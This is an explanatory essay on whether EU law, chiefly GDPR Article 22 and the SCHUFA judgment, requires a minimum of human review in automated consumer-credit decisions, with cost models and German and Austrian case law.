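# Legal rights to human intervention and how far they limit automated decision-making

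## Automated decisions, human review and what a legal floor would be

Banks, insurers, employers and public offices leave many decisions about people to software. A decision is automated when a program settles the outcome for a particular person, such as whether she gets a loan, without anyone looking at her case first. European law gives people certain rights to have a human involved in such decisions, which lawyers usually call rights to human intervention. It is less clear how far these rights limit automation. They might require a firm to have people routinely examine some share of its cases, or only to have someone available for those who ask.

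Consumer credit is a good field for working this out because European courts and legislators have addressed it in more detail than most other fields.

### A lender with a review band

A lender might take applications for car loans online. An applicant enters her income, her job and how long she has lived at her address. The lender gets her payment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records, and a statistical model turns all of this into a score. A high score means that people with similar records mostly repaid. Within seconds, and without anyone reading the application, the lender approves everyone above a certain score and refuses everyone below a lower one. A loan officer decides the applications in between, and may first ask for payslips or call to find out why an applicant missed two payments.

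Lenders have long worked this way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises US banks, and its examination manual includes a chapter, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from 2007), that defines a cut-off score as the point below which a bank will not extend credit and at or above which it will. According to the chapter, some banks have "cut-off bands", ranges of scores that trigger further review by a person. A lender with such a review band has two cut-offs, one at each edge. A lender that uses two different scores also gets a middle group, because an applicant can pass one cut-off and fail the other.

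Scores and cut-offs become less predictive as the economy and the lender's customers change, so lenders keep adjusting them. According to the FDIC, one of the most common adjustments, and often the easiest, is moving the cut-off to keep losses at a target level. The loan officer's workload therefore depends on two numbers, which the lender's managers can change without building anything new.

The automated decision rate is the share of all cases in which nobody examines the application before the decision. If 20 of every 100 applications fall inside the review band, the rate is 80%. Lenders' published figures often measure something narrower. The US lending platform Upstart reported in August 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, up from 69% in its *2021 Annual Report*. Both figures count only loans, so they exclude applicants whom the software turned away.

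### Why firms keep reviewers, and why they keep fewer

A lender has reasons of its own to keep a review band, whatever the law. Two applicants on either side of a cut-off may differ by a single point, so the score gives little ground for treating them differently, and a wrong decision costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads financial documents, contains a simple rule for when a human check pays. Let *q* be the probability that the software's output is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and $r_H$ the probability that an error remains after the review. Accepting the output at once brings an expected loss of $(1-q)L$. Reviewing it brings an expected loss of $c + r_H L$. Review is cheaper when the second quantity is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

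$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

The rule also applies to lending if "correct" means the decision that the lender's own policy would give on true and complete facts. Neither the model nor the loan officer can look up whether the applicant will repay, so a human check fixes less in lending than it does with a smudged invoice. Some invented figures show how the threshold changes.

| Situation | Loss from an error | Cost of a review | Errors left after review | Review pays when *q* is below |
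|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval | €1,000 | €50 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Wrong approval, dearer staff | €1,000 | €150 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Wrong approval, weaker reviewers | €1,000 | €50 | 40% | 0.55 |
| Wrong refusal | €250 | €50 | 20% | 0.60 |

Fewer applications go to human review when the model improves or when reviews become more expensive. A better model leaves the threshold unchanged, but fewer applications fall below it. More expensive reviews lower the threshold itself. If it reaches zero, human review is never justified on cost grounds, however uncertain the model's prediction is.

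Staff costs are large enough to matter. WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026), an American news article on mortgages, cites 2023 figures from the mortgage company Freddie Mac showing that originating a loan cost about $11,600, roughly two-thirds of it for labour. A lender may even drop reviews knowing that it will make more mistakes. Experian's *Application auto-decisioning* (2012), a credit bureau's advice to lenders, recommended automatic decisions for one class of applications because lenders would have lower operating costs and still earn an acceptable return overall, despite somewhat higher credit losses.

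Reviewers also bring legal risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that loan officers who depart from the score inconsistently may treat similar applicants differently on a ground the law forbids, and that a subjective second review without clear guidelines can have the same result. A lender's compliance department may therefore also want a narrow review band. Still, the band has not vanished, as a 2026 article in International Finance describes loan officers spending more of their time on borderline applications and complex deals.

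The last row of the table matters most for the law. When the lender wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, it loses the profit on one loan, but she loses the car and perhaps the job she needed it to reach. The lender's calculation leaves out her loss. If her loss were €1,000, including it would raise the loss from a wrong refusal to €1,250 and the threshold from 0.60 to 0.76, so many more refusals would be worth reviewing. A lender that minimises only its own costs will therefore review too few refusals from the applicant's point of view, even if its calculations are correct. This is an economic case for a legal minimum, but it is weaker if the reviewers are bad at the job, because a law can require review more easily than it can ensure that the review is good.

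### Standing review and review on request

Human review can be standing or on request. Standing review happens whether or not anyone asks for it, as when the loan officer works through the review band. Review on request happens only when the affected person asks for it, usually after the decision. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) illustrates the difference with two examples that the European Commission gave in 2020. In one, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, so a rejection has no effect until a person approves it. In the other, software rejects a credit card application at once, and the applicant can have a person review the rejection afterwards.

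Standing review needs enough trained staff to handle a predictable flow of cases, but a telephone line may be enough for review on request. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of EU data protection law, gives the example of an insurance customer who can call and ask a human to reconsider an automated decision about her contract.

Review on request also skews which decisions get reviewed. Lazcoz and de Hert cite two objections by the researcher Reuben Binns. First, a successful challenge takes time, confidence and knowledge, which some people have more of than others, so the procedure tends to help those who were already better placed. Second, nobody challenges a decision in their own favour, so wrongful approvals are never reviewed. The second objection may seem minor to a lender, which has its own reasons to look for bad loans, but it is more serious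 for a public benefit.

A floor is the minimum amount of standing review that the law requires of a firm. A right to review on request does not create one, because a firm that receives no requests can comply without reviewing anything. Even if every refused applicant asked for a review, the automated decision rate would not fall, because each review would come after the software had decided.

Legislators could set a floor for human review as a share of all cases, or as a class of cases, such as every refusal. In the car-loan example, a person examines applications in the middle of the range, while those with the lowest scores are all refused without human review. A lender could therefore meet a floor of 20% of all cases without a person ever looking at a clear refusal. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) points out that an organisation's process can have adequate human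 input in general and still be fully automatic for a subset of people. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, put this first among the difficulties it raises about the scope of the European rule.

### The institutions involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. It places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in the example is the lender. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions as consent, contract and authorisation by law.

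An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive instead sets out rules that each country must put into its own national law, as Goodman and Flaxman explain in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), so the details can vary between countries. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a separate right to human assessment.

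The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on the meaning of EU law. When a case depends on EU law, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret that law, then decide the dispute itself. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how a court in Wiesbaden did this after a German consumer was refused a loan, which led in December 2023 to the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22.

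That case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. Credit bureaus gather payment records from many lenders and sell scores based on them. Lenders decide whether to grant loans, but many automatically refuse anyone whose bureau score is below a threshold. Belgium and France have no such agencies, according to Genicot.

### What would count as evidence

European law could contain a real floor on human review. The clearest sign in a legal text would be a duty that binds the firm before any applicant acts. In enforcement, it would be a regulator penalising a firm for having no reviewers even though no customer had complained. In lenders' behaviour, the sign would be a review band that stops narrowing at a point where costs alone would have narrowed it further. A wide band is weak evidence of a floor, because the lender may be keeping it for its own profit.

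If the law requires human review only when an applicant requests it, lenders can raise the share of decisions they automate towards 100% without breaking it. The number of reviews is then the number of adverse automated decisions multiplied by the request rate, the share of people with such a decision who ask for a person to review it. It would also help to know the reversal rate, the share of these reviews that change the original decision. A high reversal rate with a low request rate would suggest that many wrong refusals stand because nobody questioned them, although it could also mean that the people who ask are those with the strongest cases.

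The law could also require standing review but produce something much weaker in practice, if its exceptions are so broad that most firms fall within them. History gives some reason to expect this. The GDPR's rule had a predecessor in a 1995 directive, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* records that this earlier rule remained a "dead letter".

Human reviewers may "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to decide for themselves (Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2018). The Court of Justice addressed a related problem in the SCHUFA case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the court's test as whether the earlier automated result was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible could have decided otherwise.

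The natural measure is the override rate, the share of cases in standing review in which the person departs from the system's recommendation. A rate close to zero may mean that reviewers approve recommendations without scrutiny, but careful reviewers working with an excellent model would also seldom disagree with it. Telling these apart requires knowing how long reviewers spend on a case, what information they see beyond the score, and whether they notice when the score is wrong. A lender could test the last of these by slipping applications with known errors into the loan officers' queue and counting how many they catch.

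## What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids and what it guarantees

Article 22 has four paragraphs. Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. Paragraph 3 lists the safeguards that a firm owes people when it relies on a contract or on consent, and paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data such as health records. No paragraph sets a number or share of cases that a human must review, so any minimum has to be inferred from the paragraphs taken together.

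### How a case passes through the article

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) applies only when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court gave the word a broad meaning. Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the regulation's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the car loan is an easy case. Scores, rankings and recommendations are harder because they only inform a later decision. In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of Article 22's predecessor, Bygrave (2000) argued that a firm could not escape the rule by labelling an output "advice", but that the rule applied only if the output bound the firm to some degree,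 so that the firm was likely to act on it. The SCHUFA judgment held that some credit scores count as decisions.

On Bygrave's account, a decision is "solely" automated when no person exercises real influence over the result, even if someone formally signs it. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" under each refusal therefore does not take the case outside the article. "Solely" cannot mean that no human had anything to do with the outcome, a reading Bygrave rejected, because people write the software and the rule would then never apply.

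A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as when an authority denies a housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. The car buyer had no right to a loan, so the refusal fits better under "similarly significant". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, listed eligibility for credit as an example in guidelines finalised in 2018. Smaller setbacks can fall below the threshold. After reviewing national rulings on companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, Mike (2026) proposes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that software does not significantly affect people when it merely passes them over in a single transaction, but does when it flags or downranks them, because that changes their standing in the system and their access to later opportunities.

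If all three conditions hold, the lender needs an exception to let software decide alone. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. The applicant gets safeguards when an exception applies. Otherwise, the lender must give a person a real part in the decision or stop making such decisions.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

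The rule goes back to a French data protection law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*. It barred government bodies and private firms from basing a decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct solely on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Judges could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all, because the sentence about court decisions in the text that the French Sénat adopted lacks the word "solely". A section separate from these bans, which Bygrave reproduces, gave people the right to find out and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them.

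Few countries copied it. Bygrave found that only Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's of 1992 had similar provisions before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. In 1990, the European Commission had proposed a version for the directive, this time worded as a right. The Commission wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them, which they would lose if institutions relied only on a "data shadow".

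An amended proposal of 1992 limited the right to decisions that adversely affected the person. The Commission's commentary, which Bygrave quotes, gave lending as an example. A lender could approve loans on the basis of an automatic assessment, but after a negative score it had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. With that safeguard, a person would have reviewed every refusal before it became final. But the Commission offered it only as an example, and the final directive did not require it.

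Article 15 of the 1995 directive kept the form of a right but dropped the word "adversely". It also applied only if the processing was intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. In Bygrave's example, a machine's refusal to give a bank customer cash does not meet this condition if the reason is that her account is empty, but it does if the reason is an automated analysis of her payment history. Article 22 drops this separate condition, although recital 71 still refers to evaluating personal aspects.

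Hardly anyone used the older rule. Edwards and Veale (2018) report in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that even lawyers paid it little attention and that it rarely reached the courts. In 2000, Bygrave had compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions was not met. Fully automated decisions of the kind it covered were also still rare. Even a person who invoked the right successfully gained little, since on Bygrave's reading the firm had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

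This record is a poor guide to how often people would use such a rule now that software alone decides many loan applications. It does suggest that few people will use a right with many conditions and a modest benefit. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, concluded that Article 22 offered stronger protection on paper than its predecessor but doubted it would have much practical effect on automated profiling.

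### A prohibition or a right to object

Countries implemented the 1995 rule differently. Bygrave contrasts Belgium, which prohibited the decisions it covered outright, with Norway, which gave people a right they could choose to use. In Norway a firm could go on deciding automatically about everyone who did not object. The GDPR, as a regulation, was supposed to end such differences. Its drafters kept the word "right", and *The right not to be subject to automated decision-making* examines which of the two models the GDPR adopted.

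Those who read Article 22 as a right to object could point first to the word "right" in paragraph 1. That paragraph also appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, in a section headed "Right to object and automated individual decision-making". When the legislators wanted a ban, they wrote it explicitly, as in Article 9, which provides that processing data about health, religion and similar matters "shall be prohibited". Edwards and Veale described Article 22 as merely a right to stop processing unless a human reviews the challenged decision. Mike names Tosoni (2021) and Thouvenin and colleagues (2022) as defenders of this minority view.

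The Article 29 Working Party took the opposite position, that Article 22 is a prohibition. When it published its draft guidelines in 2017, Meyer wrote in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* that this claim had caused surprise and did not seem to match the text. The working party kept the claim in the final version and added an annex defending it. Some of the arguments in the annex only rebut objections. For example, Article 22 appears in the chapter on individual rights, but its position there proves little, because the same chapter contains the duties to inform people in Articles 13 and 14, which a firm has to fulfil without anyone asking. Other arguments directly support a prohibition. According to recital 71, automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted situations, which implies that they are not allowed elsewhere.

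The working party also argued that an exception for consent would make no sense if paragraph 1 were a right to object, because nobody can consent and object to the same processing. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the drafters could have meant consent to waive a later objection.

Its argument about the safeguards is harder to answer. If paragraph 1 were a right to object, a person who objected would get a human to look at her case. But paragraph 3 already gives her a human on request when the firm relies on a contract or on consent. She would be in nearly the same position whether or not one of those exceptions applied, and the drafters would have had little reason to write them. (Nearly, because an objection made in advance might stop the automated decision altogether.)

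The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in the SCHUFA judgment. It held that paragraph 1 contains a "prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the affected person does not invoke it. The court referred to the opinion of its Advocate General, who proposes an answer before the judges decide, but did not discuss the competing arguments about the wording. Tosoni's side may therefore feel that nobody refuted its arguments, but firms and national courts have to follow the ruling, and Mike treats the debate as closed.

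In an invented example, a lender's software refuses 1,000 people in a month, and 30 of them would ask for a person to examine the refusal if they had the right to. The table shows how many refusals a person would have to examine, depending on the answer.

| Meaning of paragraph 1 | No exception applies | An exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 1,000 | 30 |
| Right to object | 30 | 30 |

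Where no exception applies, Article 22 requires human review of every significant decision, so a lender must have a person review every refusal, whether or not the applicant asks. If the lender can rely on an exception, it must provide review only when an applicant requests it, as under a right to object. Article 22 therefore sets no minimum number of reviews for decisions within the exceptions. The number of such decisions depends on how widely courts and legislators draw the exceptions.

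The prohibition helps even people who would never have objected. A data protection authority can act against a lender that has no lawful exception even if none of the refused applicants complained, and the lender has to show that an exception covers its decisions. Mike points out that under a right to object, people would first have to learn that software had decided their case.

### What the safeguards require

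When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to take "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. These must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. The refused car buyer could ask the lender to involve a loan officer, explain that she missed two payments because her employer paid her late, and argue that the refusal was a mistake. When the firm relies on a law instead, that law must contain the safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must include at least the same three rights.

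The human reviewer works for the lender or on its behalf, so the applicant is not appealing to an outside body. According to the working party's guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. The applicant has no right to a different outcome.

Paragraph 3 does not require this review to happen before the decision. The right to contest presupposes that a decision already exists. The right to express a point of view leaves the timing more open. Bygrave presumed that a similar safeguard in the 1995 directive had to let people speak before any final decision, and the same argument could be made about the GDPR. The working party's examples, however, describe review afterwards. In one, a lender gives applicants contact details so that they can ask it to reconsider a refusal. In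 another, which the guidelines recommend as good practice, the automated decision comes with a link to an appeals process, a timescale for the review and a named contact.

Paragraph 3 also does not require review for a set share of cases. While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, ACCIS (2015), the European association of credit bureaus, opposed mandatory human assessment of all decisions based on automated profiling. It argued that such a duty would lengthen waiting times, make it impossible to lend at the point of sale and increase the risk of bias. The adopted article imposes such a duty only where none of the exceptions applies. The words "at least" in paragraph 3 allow a court to demand more in a particular setting, perhaps even prior review where a later correction would come too late, but they do not themselves require firms to do more.

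Recital 71 goes further than the article by adding specific information for the person and an explanation of the decision to the list of safeguards. It also recommends sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and it advises against applying automated decisions to children. Edwards and Veale note that lawyers usually treat recitals as helpful for interpretation but not binding, although this is contested and practice differs between countries. In the SCHUFA judgment, however, the court held that where a national law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include two of the recital's measures, the duties to use appropriate statistical procedures and to minimise errors. These duties concern the quality of the model, so a lender can fulfil them without anyone reading the applications.

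The Court of Justice has since recognised a right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court held that a firm must give this information in an intelligible form even when it claims a trade secret. Mike reports that the court saw the information as mainly a way to enable people to use their rights under Article 22(3).

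Better information may well lead more people to ask for a review, since an applicant who does not know that her refusal was automated has little reason to request one. In March 2022, according to Mike, the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank for giving customers deficient information about its automated credit decisions. The bank had listed the types of data it used without explaining which circumstances would always lead to a refusal. Because the fine concerned information, it is not evidence that the law obliges a lender to keep people reviewing cases.

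### Whether approvals count

A right to object would hardly affect loan approvals, since applicants have little reason to challenge them. But a prohibition applies even if nobody complains, so if approvals also count as decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, a lender needs an exception for every automated approval as well as every automated refusal.

Read literally, paragraph 1 covers approvals. A loan agreement has a legal effect because it obliges the borrower to repay, and the paragraph does not require the effect to be bad. The history is less clear. Bygrave acknowledged that the removal of "adversely" from the draft directive might point to a wider rule, but he thought it extremely doubtful that the directive covered purely beneficial decisions. One of his reasons was a clause that allowed automated decisions about a contract whenever they granted the person's request.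 Article 22's contract exception instead requires the automated decision to be necessary, whether it is an approval or a refusal, so that part of his argument does not apply to the GDPR.

Official explanations of Article 22 focus on unfavourable decisions. Recital 71 gives the example of a refused credit application, and most of the working party's examples are also denials. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, describes the rule as covering decisions that have legal effects or affect people "negatively". In SCHUFA, the judges found a significant effect because a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They had no reason to consider the effect of a high score.

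Many approvals are not purely beneficial. Bygrave imagined a customer who is happy with the loan terms a bank's automated service offers her and does not know that the software overlooked facts that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. An approval at a high interest rate is in part a refusal of a lower one, and the working party accepted that automated pricing can be significant if it puts a product out of someone's reach. An approval can also harm a borrower who cannot afford the repayments. A rule that covered only outright refusals would not protect any of these people, and they are unlikely to ask for a review.

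Whether approvals count as well as refusals can greatly change the permitted automated decision rate. Suppose a lender approves 70 of every 100 applicants and has no exception to rely on. If only refusals count, a person must take part in 30 decisions and the rate can reach 70%. If approvals count too, the rate is zero. In the first case, the lender could truthfully advertise that it approves all its loans without human involvement, even though its staff examined every refusal. The Commission had this arrangement in mind in 1992. If the lender can rely on the contract exception for both kinds of decision, the law does not require routine human review of either. Counting approvals would then mainly oblige the lender to tell successful applicants, too, that software decided their case and how it did so.

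## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 restricts only decisions, so it does not apply to a firm that has not made one. In lending, a credit bureau often calculates a score and a bank applies it, and each can tell a rejected applicant that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in case C-634/21, the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023.

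### A refused loan and two firms

In July 2018 a German consumer, identified in court papers as OQ, applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, which sells consumer credit under the name EasyCredit. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press account, reports that SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of OQ failing to pay anyone. The score came from a model made specifically for EasyCredit. It gave harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks because EasyCredit attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans and the model reflected TeamBank's own experience of defaults.

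OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information, and that its business customers made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

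The Wiesbaden judges doubted SCHUFA's defence. They found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. They therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a bureau already makes a decision under Article 22(1) when it automatically calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

### How the court reasoned

The court began with the first of the three conditions in Article 22(1), that there be a "decision". It read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, even when that result is only a probability. The second condition, that the decision be solely automated, needed little argument, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question referred to the court described the calculation as automated. For this condition, the court looked for human involvement at SCHUFA and did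 not consider whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application.

The third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, was harder to meet because a credit score does not affect anyone until a lender uses it. The court relied on the premise in the question that the lender draws strongly on the score and nearly always refuses credit when the score is poor. On that premise, the score itself significantly affects the applicant. Calculating it is therefore a decision when it plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

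The judges supported this with an argument about circumvention. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau's calculation would be a preparatory step outside Article 22, however much depended on it. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. TeamBank would owe her one, but asking it would not help, because a lender generally does not know how the bureau calculated the score.

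Credit bureaus may not calculate a score that plays this role unless one of the exceptions applies. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act provides such an exception. They had already expressed serious doubts, because that section regulates how firms use scores and does not mention calculating them.

The court accepted the Wiesbaden court's findings and did not examine how lenders in general use scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal commentary for the payments industry, stresses that the judges did not presume that SCHUFA scores usually determine lending decisions and left national courts to establish this case by case. The judgment also sets no threshold. Refusal in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 80% or 60% of cases would be.

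### What a signature at the bank changes

Suppose a bank has a loan officer open every application with a low bureau score and sign the result, and she refuses 97 of the 100 such applications that arrive in a month. Before the judgment, the bank and the bureau could have argued that there was no solely automated decision, since the officer decided and the bureau advised her. The bureau can no longer argue this. The score counts as a decision when the bureau calculates it, and the officer's later review doesn't add human involvement to that calculation.

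The loan officer's work still matters as evidence. If she read payslips, called applicants and approved 40 of the 100, it would be hard to argue that the score determined the outcome, and the bureau's calculation would probably fall outside Article 22. The bank's override rate, 3% in the first case and 40% in the second, therefore affects whether the bureau has broken the law, even though the bureau does not employ the loan officer and may never learn the rate.

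The bank's refusal is a separate decision, and a 3% override rate would make many people doubt that the officer has a real part in it.

SCHUFA's position is awkward because it sells scores to many lenders. According to PPC Land, it handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day. One customer may use the score as a cut-off while another treats it as one factor among ten, so the same person's score can be a decision for the first customer but only information for the second. A bureau could contractually require its customers never to rely decisively on the score, but it would have to trust them to comply.

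### How strongly is "strongly"?

German courts have disagreed about how an applicant shows that a lender drew strongly on her score. The regional courts, which hear such claims first, have tended to make this easy to show. In LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (26 March 2025), the claimant said he had repaid loans on time for almost 30 years before banks began refusing him in 2022. SCHUFA gave him a basic score of 9.91%, with no payment problems on record. SCHUFA argued that lenders look at much more than its score, including income and assets, which it does not know.

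The court in Bamberg rejected this argument, reasoning that lenders would not pay for scores that made no difference to them. Letters from several banks confirmed this, although only some concerned the claimant. The court also held that a score can be decisive without being the only reason for a refusal. This reading is generous, because a lender may well pay for information that changes its decision in only one case out of ten. The fee shows that the score has some value to the lender, but it is weaker evidence of how much the lender's decisions depend on it.

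Other regional courts reached similar results through different reasoning. LG Bayreuth (2025) awarded a claimant €3,000, holding that the paid use of the score and SCHUFA's central place in the credit market created a presumption that SCHUFA had to rebut. PayTechLaw reports that the regional court in Leipzig went further in May 2024 and accepted an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. Logan's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*, an article for foreigners living in Germany, reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score. The article doesn't give the case number, the date of the judgment or how the court established that the score was decisive, so the case adds little to the law.

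The higher regional courts, which hear appeals, have been much stricter. OLG München (2025), in a notice to the parties dated 14 July, required the applicant to show concretely that a firm's decision about him rested solely or at least decisively on the score. It held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere calculation of a probability. PayTechLaw describes similar appeal decisions in Nuremberg and an earlier one in Munich. These courts reasoned, among other things, that a general presumption that the score is decisive is implausible because German credit law already requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets.

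Austria's supreme administrative court also takes the strict view. In a case the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided on 11 June 2026, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The lower court found that the company could refuse instalment payments automatically after a bad result, but it never established whether the company had refused him anything, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned its ruling. The man had only asked for an explanation of the scoring, but his right to one depended on whether Article 22 applied.

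The stricter reading is closer to the judgment, which concerned an actual refusal and a finding about what banks do with poor scores. But it puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who can't see inside the lender's process and has no evidence if the lender refuses her without giving reasons. The Court of Justice may get a chance to say more. In December 2025, Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, noted another request for a ruling on automated scoring under Article 22.

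The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case at first instance on 19 November 2025, according to the law journal HessVBl (2026). PPC Land reports that TeamBank obtained the special SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages, but described it as one factor alongside income and existing debts. The court considered this reliance strong enough regardless of the other factors. A lender that uses a score tailored to one product because the standard score predicts too little there presumably gives the tailored score considerable weight.

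OQ won an explanation. The judges followed the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, general information is not enough, and SCHUFA has to describe how it arrived at this particular score. It adds that the Hesse commissioner must take action against SCHUFA but may choose the means. OQ had asked for information and erasure, so the order did not give her a person to reconsider the score or the loan. The ruling came more than seven years after TeamBank refused her, and the court allowed an appeal.

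### Whether lenders have to keep real discretion

Logan's article also contains a popular reading of the SCHUFA judgment, that bureaus may issue automated scores but banks and landlords may not accept or reject people based solely on them. If that were right, every lender that uses bureau scores would need staff with the power to depart from them, and the judgment would have come close to setting a minimum level of human involvement.

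It is not what the court held. The exceptions still apply, and a lender that can rely on one may let software decide alone.

A better argument for the same conclusion starts with the bureau, which can hardly use the contract exception because it has no contract with the applicant. SCHUFA asked the court in Bamberg to interpret the exception broadly enough to cover the three-way relationship between applicant, lender and bureau. The court refused because a firm could then remove the applicant's protection simply by bringing in a third party. Without consent or a suitable law, the bureau's scoring is lawful only if its customers do not rely decisively on the score. Lenders that want to keep buying scores would therefore have to retain some discretion so that the bureau's scoring stays lawful.

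This argument has some force, but "discretion" does not require a person. The test is how much weight the lender gives the score, and a lender can reduce that weight with software. It might put the bureau's score into its own model together with income, job history and existing debts. If the model approved 35 of every 100 applicants with a poor bureau score because their incomes were high, a poor score would no longer almost always lead to refusal, even though nobody had read the applications.

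| What the lender does with a poor bureau score | Is the score a decision by the bureau? | Is the lender's own refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below a cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| Staff sign each refusal and almost never depart from the score | Yes | Yes, if they have no real part |
| Software weighs the score with other data and approves many low scorers | Probably not | Yes |
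| Staff study the applications and approve many low scorers | Probably not | No |

The arrangements in the third and fourth rows help the bureau equally, but only the fourth involves human review. A lender in the third row still makes solely automated decisions and needs an exception for them. Unlike the bureau, it is negotiating a contract with the applicant, so it can at least invoke the contract exception. If that exception applies, the lender can continue to automate every decision and provide human review only on request.

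It is unclear how far lenders can avoid Article 22 by having software combine a credit score with other factors. TeamBank did weigh the score against other factors, but the Wiesbaden court still applied Article 22. Under the strict approach taken in Munich, an applicant would struggle to prove that one input to a lender's model had decided her case. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside the rule to show that they assess the whole application and that the score is not decisive. This evidence may include documented human involvement.

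Lenders also face little legal risk so far. According to the same commentary, claimants had sued only SCHUFA. Most legal authors do not think that a bureau's unlawful calculation of a score automatically makes the lender's use of it unlawful. A lender that knows about the illegality, or shares responsibility for it, is in a worse position. The bureau pays the damages, while the lender still decides how much weight to give the score and whether to employ anyone to question it.

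SCHUFA has not responded to the ruling by involving people in scoring. It told the court in Bamberg that it could only score automatically. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, so that consumers can add up their own points. This should make errors easier to notice, but a computer still calculates every score. A planned section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act is meant to give scoring a legal basis, which would remove much of the pressure on credit bureaus to change anything else.

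### Who owes the applicant a person

The controller must provide human intervention, and after the SCHUFA judgment there can be two controllers, the credit bureau for the score and the lender for the refusal. An applicant could in principle request human intervention from each.

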